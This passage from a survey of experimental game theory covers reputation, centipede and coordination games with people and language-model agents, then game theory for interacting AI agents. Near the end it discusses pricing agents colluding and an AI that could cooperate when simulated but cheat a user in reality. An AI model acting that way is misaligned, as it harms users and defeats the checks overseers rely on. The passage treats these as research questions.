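In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the chain-store reasoning of Kreps and Wilson in a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend and, if so, the borrower repays or defaults. Later lenders can see what happened. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but a small fraction, whose size everyone knows, earn more by repaying.

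Like the monopolist fighting early entrants, ordinary borrowers should repay at first and default more and more often towards the end. After many repetitions, people did roughly this, except that ordinary borrowers repaid more often and for longer than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders came to the experiment with a "homemade" prior, a belief that there was an extra 17 per cent chance that the borrower preferred to repay.

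The model's fit isn't surprising if the experimenter can choose the prior after seeing the results. A stronger test is whether the same prior works when the game changes. Other experimenters repeated the lending game with the original payoffs and got similar results. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in a direction the theory didn't predict, and a homemade prior of this kind couldn't explain it.

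In *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, Schmidt (1994) later compared several versions of the theory on data from these experiments. In one version, every move has a small chance of going wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post, so a single missed payment doesn't prove that the borrower is dishonest. Some versions fitted well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied between experimental designs. So the lending games support the theory's general account of how reputations rise and collapse, but not its numerical predictions.

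### Students and chess players in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the best-known experiment on the centipede game, in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. Embrey and colleagues report in the *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that fewer than 10 per cent of players ended the game at the first move even after ten games, and fewer than 2 per cent did in a longer version. Most people learned to stop earlier, but some never stopped. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain much of this with a model in which about 5 per cent of players are altruists and the rest partly imitate them.

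Perhaps students pass because they can't do the backward induction. Chess players ought to be better at it. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, found that 69 per cent of highly ranked chess players stopped at the first move, and that every grandmaster did. But Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found that very strong chess players almost never stopped at the first move.

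Levitt and colleagues added a game that tests backward induction more directly. Two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who has worked out the solution doesn't need to guess what her opponent believes, because the solution works against anyone. Many of the chess players solved this game, but their success had no systematic relation to what they did in the centipede game. So a player can be able to reason backwards and still pass in the centipede game.

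A player may pass because she doubts that her opponent will stop, or because she wants both of them to earn more. In another part of Palacios-Huerta and Volij's study, students came close to the backward-induction outcome when they knew they were playing against chess players. This suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter a great deal. But it doesn't explain why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently, and that conflict is a reason not to treat either result as typical of experts.

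### Designs that separate the explanations

We can't separate imitation, preference and limited foresight by watching one group play one repeated game. Andreoni and Miller's computers isolate imitation fairly well, because they change players' beliefs about the opponent but not the payoffs or the number of rounds. Single rounds and known last rounds isolate real preferences, since players gain nothing from imitation there. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate strategic from non-strategic motives, by Reuben and Suetens (2012) and by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014). Both found that cooperation was mainly strategic.

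If a player knows which strategy a robot opponent follows, she has no doubt about its type and presumably no wish to be generous to it, so her remaining mistakes should come from poor reasoning. In Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), people played against robots they knew would cooperate until the first defection and then defect permanently. People cooperated more than theory predicted, and some of their errors were related to differences in cognition. But the game had no fixed last round, so it doesn't test whether people foresee unravelling.

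Kagel and McGee (2016) studied how people reason by having teams of two discuss each move before making it. They found that teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be making the same plan. The teams defected earlier than individuals did, and cooperation unravelled faster, but it never disappeared. Kagel and McGee see this as a failure of common knowledge of rationality.

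Cox and colleagues (2015) tried to remove the doubt that reputation depends on. One player moved first in each round, and the experimenters showed her how the second player had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose, although the standard reputation story predicts that it should fall, because a selfish second player could no longer hide his selfishness. They explain the rise by assuming that players copy the other's moves up to a round chosen in advance, based on a naive guess about when opponents will defect.

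No single explanation fits all of these results. Some people really do prefer to cooperate, others take advantage of this, and many in the second group seem to reason only a step or two about each other.

### Coordinating with slightly different information

The experiments so far concern cooperation that common knowledge is supposed to prevent. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, instead studied coordination that common knowledge is supposed to make possible. Their subjects chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about how favourable conditions were, and in others each person saw a private signal with a small error.

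Replacing common information with private signals removes a little common knowledge and, in theory, reduces many equilibria to one. In the laboratory, it changed behaviour only slightly. With either kind of information, people took the risky action when conditions looked good enough. They were somewhat more willing to take it under common information than the unique global-games equilibrium implies, and came closer to that equilibrium with private signals. Changes in the payoffs shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, so the global-games solution was a useful guide to how people respond to incentives.

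Lederman observes that people in the mail game often choose *B* after a few messages, which counts against Rubinstein's equilibrium as a description of behaviour. But this evidence is harder to interpret, because limited reasoning, miscounting and doubts about the opponent's reasoning could all produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could start to separate these explanations by changing only what people know about their opponent, for example by telling some of them that the opponent has studied Rubinstein's proof.

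## What do language-model agents do in these games?

Researchers run these games on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The experimenter writes out the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and asks the model for its next move. This allows more control than a laboratory experiment with people, because the model can start every game with no memory of earlier partners. But companies replace their models every few months, so a result may hold only for the models in that study.

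### The last of ten rounds

In April 2026, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reported on 25 models from seven companies. The study includes 7,668 plays of ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current one, and labelled the options with neutral letters. These are the shares of cooperative choices for some of the models, which come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini):

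| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Some models cooperate far more often than this, and others less often.

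All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano faced only scripted opponents, such as tit-for-tat, constant defection and random choice, and played each of them once per game. The averages therefore don't show how much a model's choice depended on its opponent. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated, but 4.5 per cent after a defection. A player who responded at these rates regardless of the round would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate didn't fall between rounds 9 and 10, which is the clearest sign that the approaching end made no difference to its play.

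Pooling the ten games also makes the results harder to compare with theory. In one game, players share a limited resource, and the equilibrium is to take just less than the amount that would destroy it. Cooperating in the last round is therefore not always a sacrifice.

Affonso compares the Gemini 3 pattern to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. The pattern fits that equilibrium, but it also has a simpler explanation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects tit-for-tat and reasons only one step ahead would also defect only in round 10. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the chance that the opponent returns cooperation, as Andreoni and Miller did with computer opponents.

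The models' written reasoning differs in a similar way. The Claude models with high last-round cooperation refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. The Gemini 3 models often use the words "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switch to "strategic" and "defect". GPT-5 Nano uses "optimal" more than twice as often as Opus 4.6 and rarely mentions fairness. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a goal in itself for the Claude models, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction to cooperation. Word counts can't show which explanation is right, because a model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its choice.

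A model's behaviour also does not reliably carry over to its successor. Across all rounds, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28 per cent for 2.5 Flash and 57 per cent for 3 Flash. Among larger models, it rose from 23 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.4, and fell from 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 36 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about equally often overall, but 4.6 cooperated nearly twice as often as 4.5 in the last round.

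### Fixed and random endings

Models that use backward induction should cooperate less when they know which round is the last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, June 2025) tested this on six models by copying an earlier experiment with people. In some sessions, the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds. In others, it gave a probability of continuing after each round, chosen so that the expected number of rounds was the same.

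| Expected rounds | People, fixed | People, random stop | Models, fixed | Models, random stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

People and language models both cooperated more when the game's ending was random. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent increased cooperation among people but not among the models.

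In the first row, both prompts describe a single round, yet the models cooperated twice as often when told that the game would continue with probability 0 as when told that there was one round. Almost all of this difference comes from two models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time when told there was one round, and every time when told that the chance of continuing was 0. For Claude 3.7, the rate rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, hardly ever cooperated in either version. Each of these rates rests on only 32 choices, but the jump for Claude 3.5 is too large to be chance. That model seems to have responded to the wording of a repeated game rather than to the prospect of another round.

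Teo (June 2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found something similar with the Qwen 2.5 models, older models run on a researcher's own computer. Four players could keep their tokens or put them into a shared pot, where each token was worth 0.4 to every player. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Their contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's usually fall. Teo concludes that the models respond to the kind of game and don't work backwards from its end.

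That conclusion doesn't hold for all models, since the Gemini 3 models completely stopped cooperating in round 10. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports another pattern in a game where two players each choose an amount and both do better if both choose smaller amounts. The agent had been choosing 3.75, then raised its choice to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the final round, which is the exact best reply to an opponent choosing 4.5.

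Whether a model stops cooperating at the end of a game means little unless it knows when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own study on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. The version they released in March 2026 compared cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. When they checked the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds but the prompts had shown only the current round number, so the models had no known last round to reason back from.

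Cooperation can be an equilibrium in such a game. With the study's payoffs, two players who would answer any defection with permanent defection can keep cooperating if they always think another round is at least 50 per cent likely. The models cooperated about 90 per cent of the time through round 15, which is compatible with this equilibrium and does not show whether they can do backward induction.

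*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) tested five small open models, which anyone can download, over 100 rounds. The models were told only that there would be "many rounds", so the study doesn't test backward induction either, but it does test whether a lasting relationship matters. In the human data it used, people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing.

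Most of the models showed no such drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Phi cooperated in 50 per cent of rounds with changing partners, up from 28 per cent with the same partner, although a player who cooperates to protect a reputation with one partner should cooperate less when partners change. However, each figure comes from a single series of 100 rounds, and the two versions differed in more than one way because the other player in the changing-partner version was a model without memory.

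### Habit, recall or strategy

A model that cooperates in early rounds may be building a reputation, or it may have a general habit of cooperating that it learned in training. One-round games help separate these explanations because they give the model no reputation to build. GPT-4o cooperated 22 per cent of the time in Zheng and colleagues' one-round game and 47 per cent in the four-round game. As with people, only some of its cooperation seems to depend on later rounds.

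Responding to the opponent's record is weaker evidence of strategy. In one experiment from *The Memory Curse* (2026), models playing a game of trust could see the last 80 rounds. The researchers replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation, and most of the models became much more cooperative. A player protecting her reputation would cooperate more with a partner who had a better record, but so would a player who just continued the pattern she saw.

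It is also hard to call any of this irrational, because the points in a prompt are only what the experimenter asks the model to pursue. A language model that cooperates in round 10 may be giving weight to the other player's points, like the players who enjoy mutual cooperation in the second model of Kreps and colleagues.

The models' training data probably also includes discussions of these games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether this affects their play by changing the appearance of the prisoner's dilemma in steps while keeping its structure. Removing a hint about the equilibrium made no difference. But when the researchers also changed the story, rescaled the payoffs and replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", one model that had been defecting cooperated every time. It had apparently defected because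 it recognized the game, not because it calculated from the payoffs. The neutral letters in Affonso's study only partly solve this problem, because the standard version there keeps the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The wording of a prompt affects how models play even when recognition doesn't. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing the framing of the instructions produced significant differences in prisoner's dilemma play across four models. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) found that payoffs in a ten-round game depended both on whether the prompt stated the number of rounds and on which of five languages it used. The effect of wording can differ greatly between models. In a bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun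 studied, a new framing left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate at about 59 per cent but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8 per cent to over 65 per cent.

Some prompts also assign a role. Zheng and colleagues told the models they were undergraduates at a Californian university, and Gao and Raffo told theirs they were human, with "limited ability to compute optimal strategies". A model that follows such an instruction may imitate a human player instead of playing as it otherwise would.

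### How many steps ahead?

Backward induction in a ten-round game takes ten steps, and the argument against *B* in the mail game takes 34 steps when Ann's screen shows 17. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) measured how many steps models can follow, using unfamiliar games in which each additional step leads to a different choice.

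In one of these games, a player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and gets that many points. She gets 24 more if her number is exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 more if it is 1 below. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, reaching 50 after ten steps.

A study reported in August 2026 tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models followed the chain of reasoning accurately through the ten steps tested. Most errors came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than miscalculating a best reply. Accuracy dropped sharply when the models had to infer the opponent's depth from thirty of its past moves.

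So these models can follow long chains of reasoning but are worse at judging how far their opponent will reason. In Strzalecki's version of the mail game, coordination depends on that judgment.

The same distinction complicates another common measure, the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If rationality is common knowledge, every player picks 0. Teo, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. If a player starts from 50 and multiplies by two-thirds at each step of reasoning, 18 falls between the second and third steps. But 18 is also the best guess for a player who can reason all the way to 0 and expects the average to be 27.

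There is little evidence on how language models play the centipede game. Affonso included versions with six and ten moves but combined the results with those from other games in a single score for strategic depth. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a better design. It extracts the model's probabilities of taking and passing at each of six moves, from which one can calculate how often the game would end at each point. If nobody takes, the players get nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. Backward induction predicts taking at once in both, so it cannot explain why a model would pass more often in the second.

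### Unreliable messages and private signals

No published study appears to have run the electronic mail game on language models. The closest experiments involve false messages rather than lost ones. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), models play a stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag succeeds only if enough others join in, while hunting a hare is safe. The models take turns announcing their plans, but the experimenters secretly reverse some of the announcements. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) also studies coordination when some messages are hostile.

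In the stag hunt, all the players read the same transcript, so they can see which announcements have been made and are unsure only whether those announcements are true. In Rubinstein's game, every message is true, but its sender can't be sure that it arrived. We can therefore learn little about how agents handle uncertain delivery from an experiment on whether they trust announcements.

There is also no controlled test of how language models coordinate when each receives a private signal. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates depositors with language models and starts from the premise that predictions from global games depend on what people are assumed to observe. But it studies how social media spreads a bank run, and does not compare a shared signal with slightly different private ones.

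### A test of the electronic mail game

A direct test would be simple to run. The experimenter would set the payoff from *A* to 0 in every case, to avoid the equilibrium in which both players always choose *B*. A player who chooses *B* would gain 10 if the state is *b* and the other player also chooses *B*, and lose L otherwise. State *b* would have a probability of 0.4, and each message would have the same chance of getting lost. The test would use L values of 8 and 12 and three message-loss rates.

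The next table shows the most that *B* can be worth to Ann when her screen shows 1. *B* is worth this much if Bob plays *B* after a single message. In the last column, Bob's computer never replies, so she learns nothing from its silence.

| Loss rate | Replies, L = 8 | Replies, L = 12 | No replies, L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | −1.58 | 7.80 |
| 1% | 0.95 | −1.06 | 9.78 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | −1.01 | 9.98 |

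When L is 12 and the computers reply, Rubinstein's proof rules out *B* at every message count and every loss rate. When L is 8, or when there are no replies, playing *B* after one message is an equilibrium. A model that is only risk-averse should change its behaviour gradually as L rises, with no jump between 8 and 12.

Long exchanges are rare if messages often get lost. With a 10 per cent loss rate, Ann's screen reaches 17 in only about 3 per cent of the cases where the state is *b*. The experimenter should therefore ask the model directly what it would do at a given count, using a fresh conversation each time. Counts from 0 to 7, plus 17 and 40, would be enough. Testing both roles, with a hundred answers in each condition, would take 12,000 answers per model. Affonso collected over 800,000 decisions for $1,950, so cost is not an obstacle.

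The prompt should use a new story without generals or e-mail, and vary the labels and the scale of the payoffs. The length limit should also be high enough for the model to finish its answer. In the study that Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected, the limit left some answers empty, and the software silently replaced them with fixed moves.

Some controls would help to interpret the answers. First, the experimenter would announce to both players that the state is *b*. A model that still chooses *A* is cautious, and its choice when the screen shows 17 can't be used to judge how it reasons about messages. Second, the experimenter would state in the prompt that Bob is a program that plays *B* whenever its screen shows at least 1. With L at 12, Ann should then choose *A* when her screen shows 1 and *B* from 2 onwards. A model that chooses *B* at 1 has probably overlooked what the missing reply implies.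 Asking it how likely its message is to have arrived would confirm this, since the right answer is just under 50 per cent.

Third, the experimenter would vary what the model is told about the other player, who might be a person, a different model, a copy of the same model or somebody who has studied the proof. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) does something similar in simpler coordination games, including a condition with a copy. The copy condition needs care because a model might assume that its copy will make the same choice it does, which is not part of Rubinstein's reasoning.

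If a model passes the first two controls and never chooses *B* when L is 12, it behaves as Rubinstein's equilibrium predicts. If it switches to *B* at some count, that count suggests how many steps it reasons. A player who starts by guessing that the other player always chooses *B*, then reasons ten steps, switches when the screen shows 6 for Ann or 5 for Bob. If the model switches at a higher count against somebody who has studied the proof, doubts about the other player's reasoning at least partly explain its choices. If it switches at the same count against everyone, it is more likely to be following a fixed rule or reaching a limit in its own reasoning.

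## What can be predicted about interacting AI agents?

Suppose a company has two AI agents that set prices for rival shops, and two more that must switch a payment system to new software at the same time. The company wants to predict what they will do. There are three views on whether game theory can help, and which is right depends on the task. One is that it can't, because a doubt too small to measure can reverse its predictions. Another is that it can, if the company relies only on predictions that survive such doubts. The third is that the reversals don't matter, because no real agent carries out the unlimited reasoning behind them.

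### Two agents and a known end

The pricing agents set prices once a day for 20 days, and then the company replaces them. Keeping prices high counts as cooperating and undercutting as defecting, with the payoffs used in earlier sections. Here the company hopes the agents won't cooperate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives pricing as an example where cooperation between AI systems is a problem. Both agents know which day is the last, so by backward induction they undercut each other from the first day.

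A few reciprocating models can upset this prediction. Suppose a share *d* of the agents play tit-for-tat, and the ordinary ones always defect. An ordinary agent considers cooperating until the other agent defects or the last of *N* rounds arrives, and defecting from then on. Against a reciprocator, this earns *N* − 1 + 1.5 = *N* + 0.5. Against another ordinary agent, it loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting from the start earns 1.5 against a reciprocator and 0 otherwise. Starting with cooperation is therefore better if

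$$d(N+0.5) - (1-d) > 1.5d, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d > \frac{1}{N}.$$

A share above 5 per cent is enough to make the ordinary agents' constant defection unprofitable over 20 rounds, and 0.1 per cent is enough over 1,000 rounds. An ordinary agent only compares two plans here, so the prediction can fail even if no agent reasons very far.

Agents that reason further may start cooperating at much smaller shares. The next table applies the earlier reputation bounds, assuming one agent is known to be ordinary and the other has a chance *d* of being a reciprocator. The last column gives the rounds in which, if both agents move at once, the second is certain to act like a reciprocator.

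| Share *d* | 20 rounds, one moves first: both cooperate for at least | 1,000 rounds, one moves first: both cooperate for at least | 1,000 rounds, both move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 rounds | 996 rounds | First 928 |
| 1% | 13 rounds | 993 rounds | First 298 |
| 0.1% | 10 rounds | 990 rounds | No guarantee |

When both agents move at once for only 20 rounds, the general bound guarantees nothing unless *d* is above about 39 per cent.

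Tests cannot easily rule out a share of reciprocators large enough to change the prediction. If one agent moves first in a 20-round task, a share of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, is enough. Being 95 per cent confident that the true share is lower would take about 3.1 million tests without a single reciprocator. For 30 rounds it would take 3.2 billion, and for 1,000 rounds no feasible number of tests would be enough.

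But the company can still predict roughly how long the agents will cooperate. With 1,000 rounds and a first mover, they cooperate for 990 rounds if the share of reciprocators is 0.1 per cent and 996 if it is 10 per cent, so the exact share hardly matters. The fragile assumption is that the share is exactly zero. Affonso found overall cooperation rates between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent in different models, so zero would be a strange guess. These rates don't measure the share of reciprocators, though, and the theory depends on what the agents believe about each other. The prediction also assumes that the unusual models play tit-for-tat, and a different fixed plan could lead to a different result.

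The company could discourage collusion by shortening the task. With a 1 per cent share and one agent moving first, the reputation effect disappears if the task has six rounds or fewer. The agents must also be unable to recognize each other in a later task, because otherwise the tasks add up to one longer game.

### One message, two, or no limit

The payment agents face the same problem as the players in the electronic mail game. Only the first agent learns when the new software is ready, and it tells the second over a network that loses one message in a hundred. Each gains 1 if both switch to the new software, and an agent that switches alone loses 1.1. The next table compares several ways the agents could communicate once the software is ready.

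| Messages | Both switch | First agent's expected gain | Second agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, no reply | 99% | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| One message and one confirmation | 98% | 0.980 | 0.969 |
| Three copies of one message, no reply | 99.9999% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Endless confirmations, unlimited reasoning | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A confirmation only moves the risk of switching alone from the first agent to the second. If switching alone would corrupt the accounts and mean a loss of 200 instead of 1.1, neither arrangement would work, because the agent bearing the risk would expect to lose 1.01 by switching. Sending three copies would still work, since the first agent would expect to gain 0.9998. This assumes that the copies get lost independently, which isn't true if one network failure can stop all three.

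Limited reasoning makes endless confirmations less harmful. If each agent reasons only *k* steps and thinks the other reasons one step fewer, as in the earlier example, they switch together when the first *k* messages arrive. The probability of this is 0.99ᵏ, which is 97 per cent for three steps, 90 per cent for ten and 72 per cent for 33. Coordination therefore declines gradually as *k* rises, instead of failing suddenly as in Rubinstein's theory, which supports the view that real agents avoid the worst of that failure. But a new version of the model that reasons further could coordinate less well on the same network.

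If the network keeps resending a message until it arrives, the agents need no confirmations. The first agent only needs to send the message long enough before an agreed switching time, as with the generals' emissary that Gonczarowski and Moses describe.

### Predictions with a safety margin

A careful designer would look for predictions that still hold when there are small doubts about the agents' rationality. Two signs of such a prediction are that each player has only one rationalizable action, and that each player's predicted action remains best over a wide range of beliefs about the others. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, a prediction has the first property but not the second.

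Two agents together provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if both chose the same. People care only about quality, so the agents' aims are close to theirs. Yet the only rationalizable choice is 0. Level 7 is not a best reply to any belief. Once 7 is deleted, neither is 6, and so on until only 0 remains after seven rounds of deletion.

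It takes a fairly large doubt to upset the prediction here. If an agent expects the other to choose either 0 or 7, it should choose 6 instead of 0 only if it thinks 7 is more than 25 per cent likely. But if the levels run from 0 to 100, a 2 per cent chance that the other chooses 100 is enough to make 99 better than 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add levels to bring the agents' aims arbitrarily close to people's, but this also makes the prediction easier to upset.

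Typical learning algorithms are expected to end up at 0 after enough play. That is a reasonable prediction for agents that learn from long experience, but a much weaker one for two agents that meet once and know little about each other.

Limits on an agent's reasoning don't remove every jump, because jumps can also occur without any reasoning about reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear about each other's defections. As conditions change gradually, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everybody to nobody. Hammond, Chan and colleagues similarly warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that minor changes in agents or their connections can dramatically change the behaviour of a whole network.

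### Copies of one model

Unlike people, software agents may often meet exact copies of themselves, for example when two companies use the same model. If two agents have the same weights and prompt, each can predict the other's reasoning with fair confidence.

Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma believes that, whatever it chooses, the other agent will choose the same with probability *r*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*r* − 1 and defecting has one of 1.5(1 − *r*), so cooperating looks better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

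Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. Evidential decision theorists accept it because an agent's choice is evidence about the other agent's choice. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect what the other agent does, so defecting is better whatever the other agent chooses. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that Brams and Lewis had already linked the prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle on which the two theories disagree. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build agents that follow either theory.

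Even for agents that accept the evidential argument, a different prompt or version might lower *r* from 90 to 60 per cent and reverse their choice. Being copies also doesn't solve the payment agents' problem, because even if they follow exactly the same rule, they have seen different messages and neither knows what the other has seen.

### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose each company submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Tennenholtz called an equilibrium in this choice of programs a "program equilibrium". In the simplest cooperative one, both companies submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both get 1. A company that switches to any other program gets at most 0, because its opponent's program then defects.

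This program removes the doubt about the opponent's type, but only if the two players' source code matches exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

A more robust program looks for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. To see why, suppose there is a short enough proof that they both cooperate. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement proved is true. The programs' logical system can prove this conditional claim. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement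 itself, so the proof that both cooperate exists. Because the system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Programs with similar-sounding rules may still fail to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when this program plays one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, the first program always defects and the second always cooperates. In another match, the opponent cooperates with every program except a particular one. Whether the first program cooperates in return depends on an open question about how long certain proofs must be, so the result cannot yet be predicted even with both programs' complete code.

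Another approach is to simulate the opponent's program. If both programs did this before choosing, neither would finish, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) counts a program that never stops as defecting. A better program cooperates 1 per cent of the time without simulating, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, on average after about a hundred steps. Each earlier step copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. The small chance of unconditional cooperation affects every step, much as a rare state affects play at every message count in the mail game, but here both players benefit.

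This works even if the two programs' texts differ, but it can become impractical in larger groups. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that if each simulation has to run two other players, it starts almost two more simulations on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other's code, because two programs that always defect are still best replies to each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld report experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in such games. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, where more successful programs became more common, every population drawn from their main set of eight programs reached full cooperation. However, those populations already contained programs that could cooperate safely, while a learning algorithm has to discover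 them.

### When the agents see only part of each other

Real companies seldom publish everything about an agent, so Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs imperfect signals of which program they faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that a signal removed. In one series, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing an opponent with which it would normally cooperate. Every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

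Populations in this simulation change only because more successful strategies spread, so the jump doesn't require agents with unlimited reasoning ability. Its exact form varies with the assumption used to settle matches that depend on the open question about proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

They also prove that partial transparency sometimes makes no difference. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any choice the player wants, the outcomes of pure equilibria, where nobody randomizes, are exactly those of the original game. A public model with a private prompt could fit this description. Even if two companies use the same published model, the published weights don't support cooperation if a hidden instruction can make the model defect.

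Simulation can also build trust when only one side can simulate the other and must pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank.

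Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, she simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company has it cheat 7 per cent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. The chance of cheating is 1 per cent for every $1,000 that simulation costs, and this equilibrium lasts until the cost reaches $20,000. Above that, Alice doesn't trust the AI, and the company's expected gain drops to nothing. The equilibrium without trust also exists at a cost of $7,000, so Alice won't necessarily simulate the AI even when she can.

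Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't react if it can. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in reality. An AI that can't tell has a reason to behave well, because its choice may decide whether Alice trusts it. The strength of this reason depends on the probability the AI assigns to being in a simulation, a question that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe as unsettled.

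### A proof that learning agents approach equilibrium

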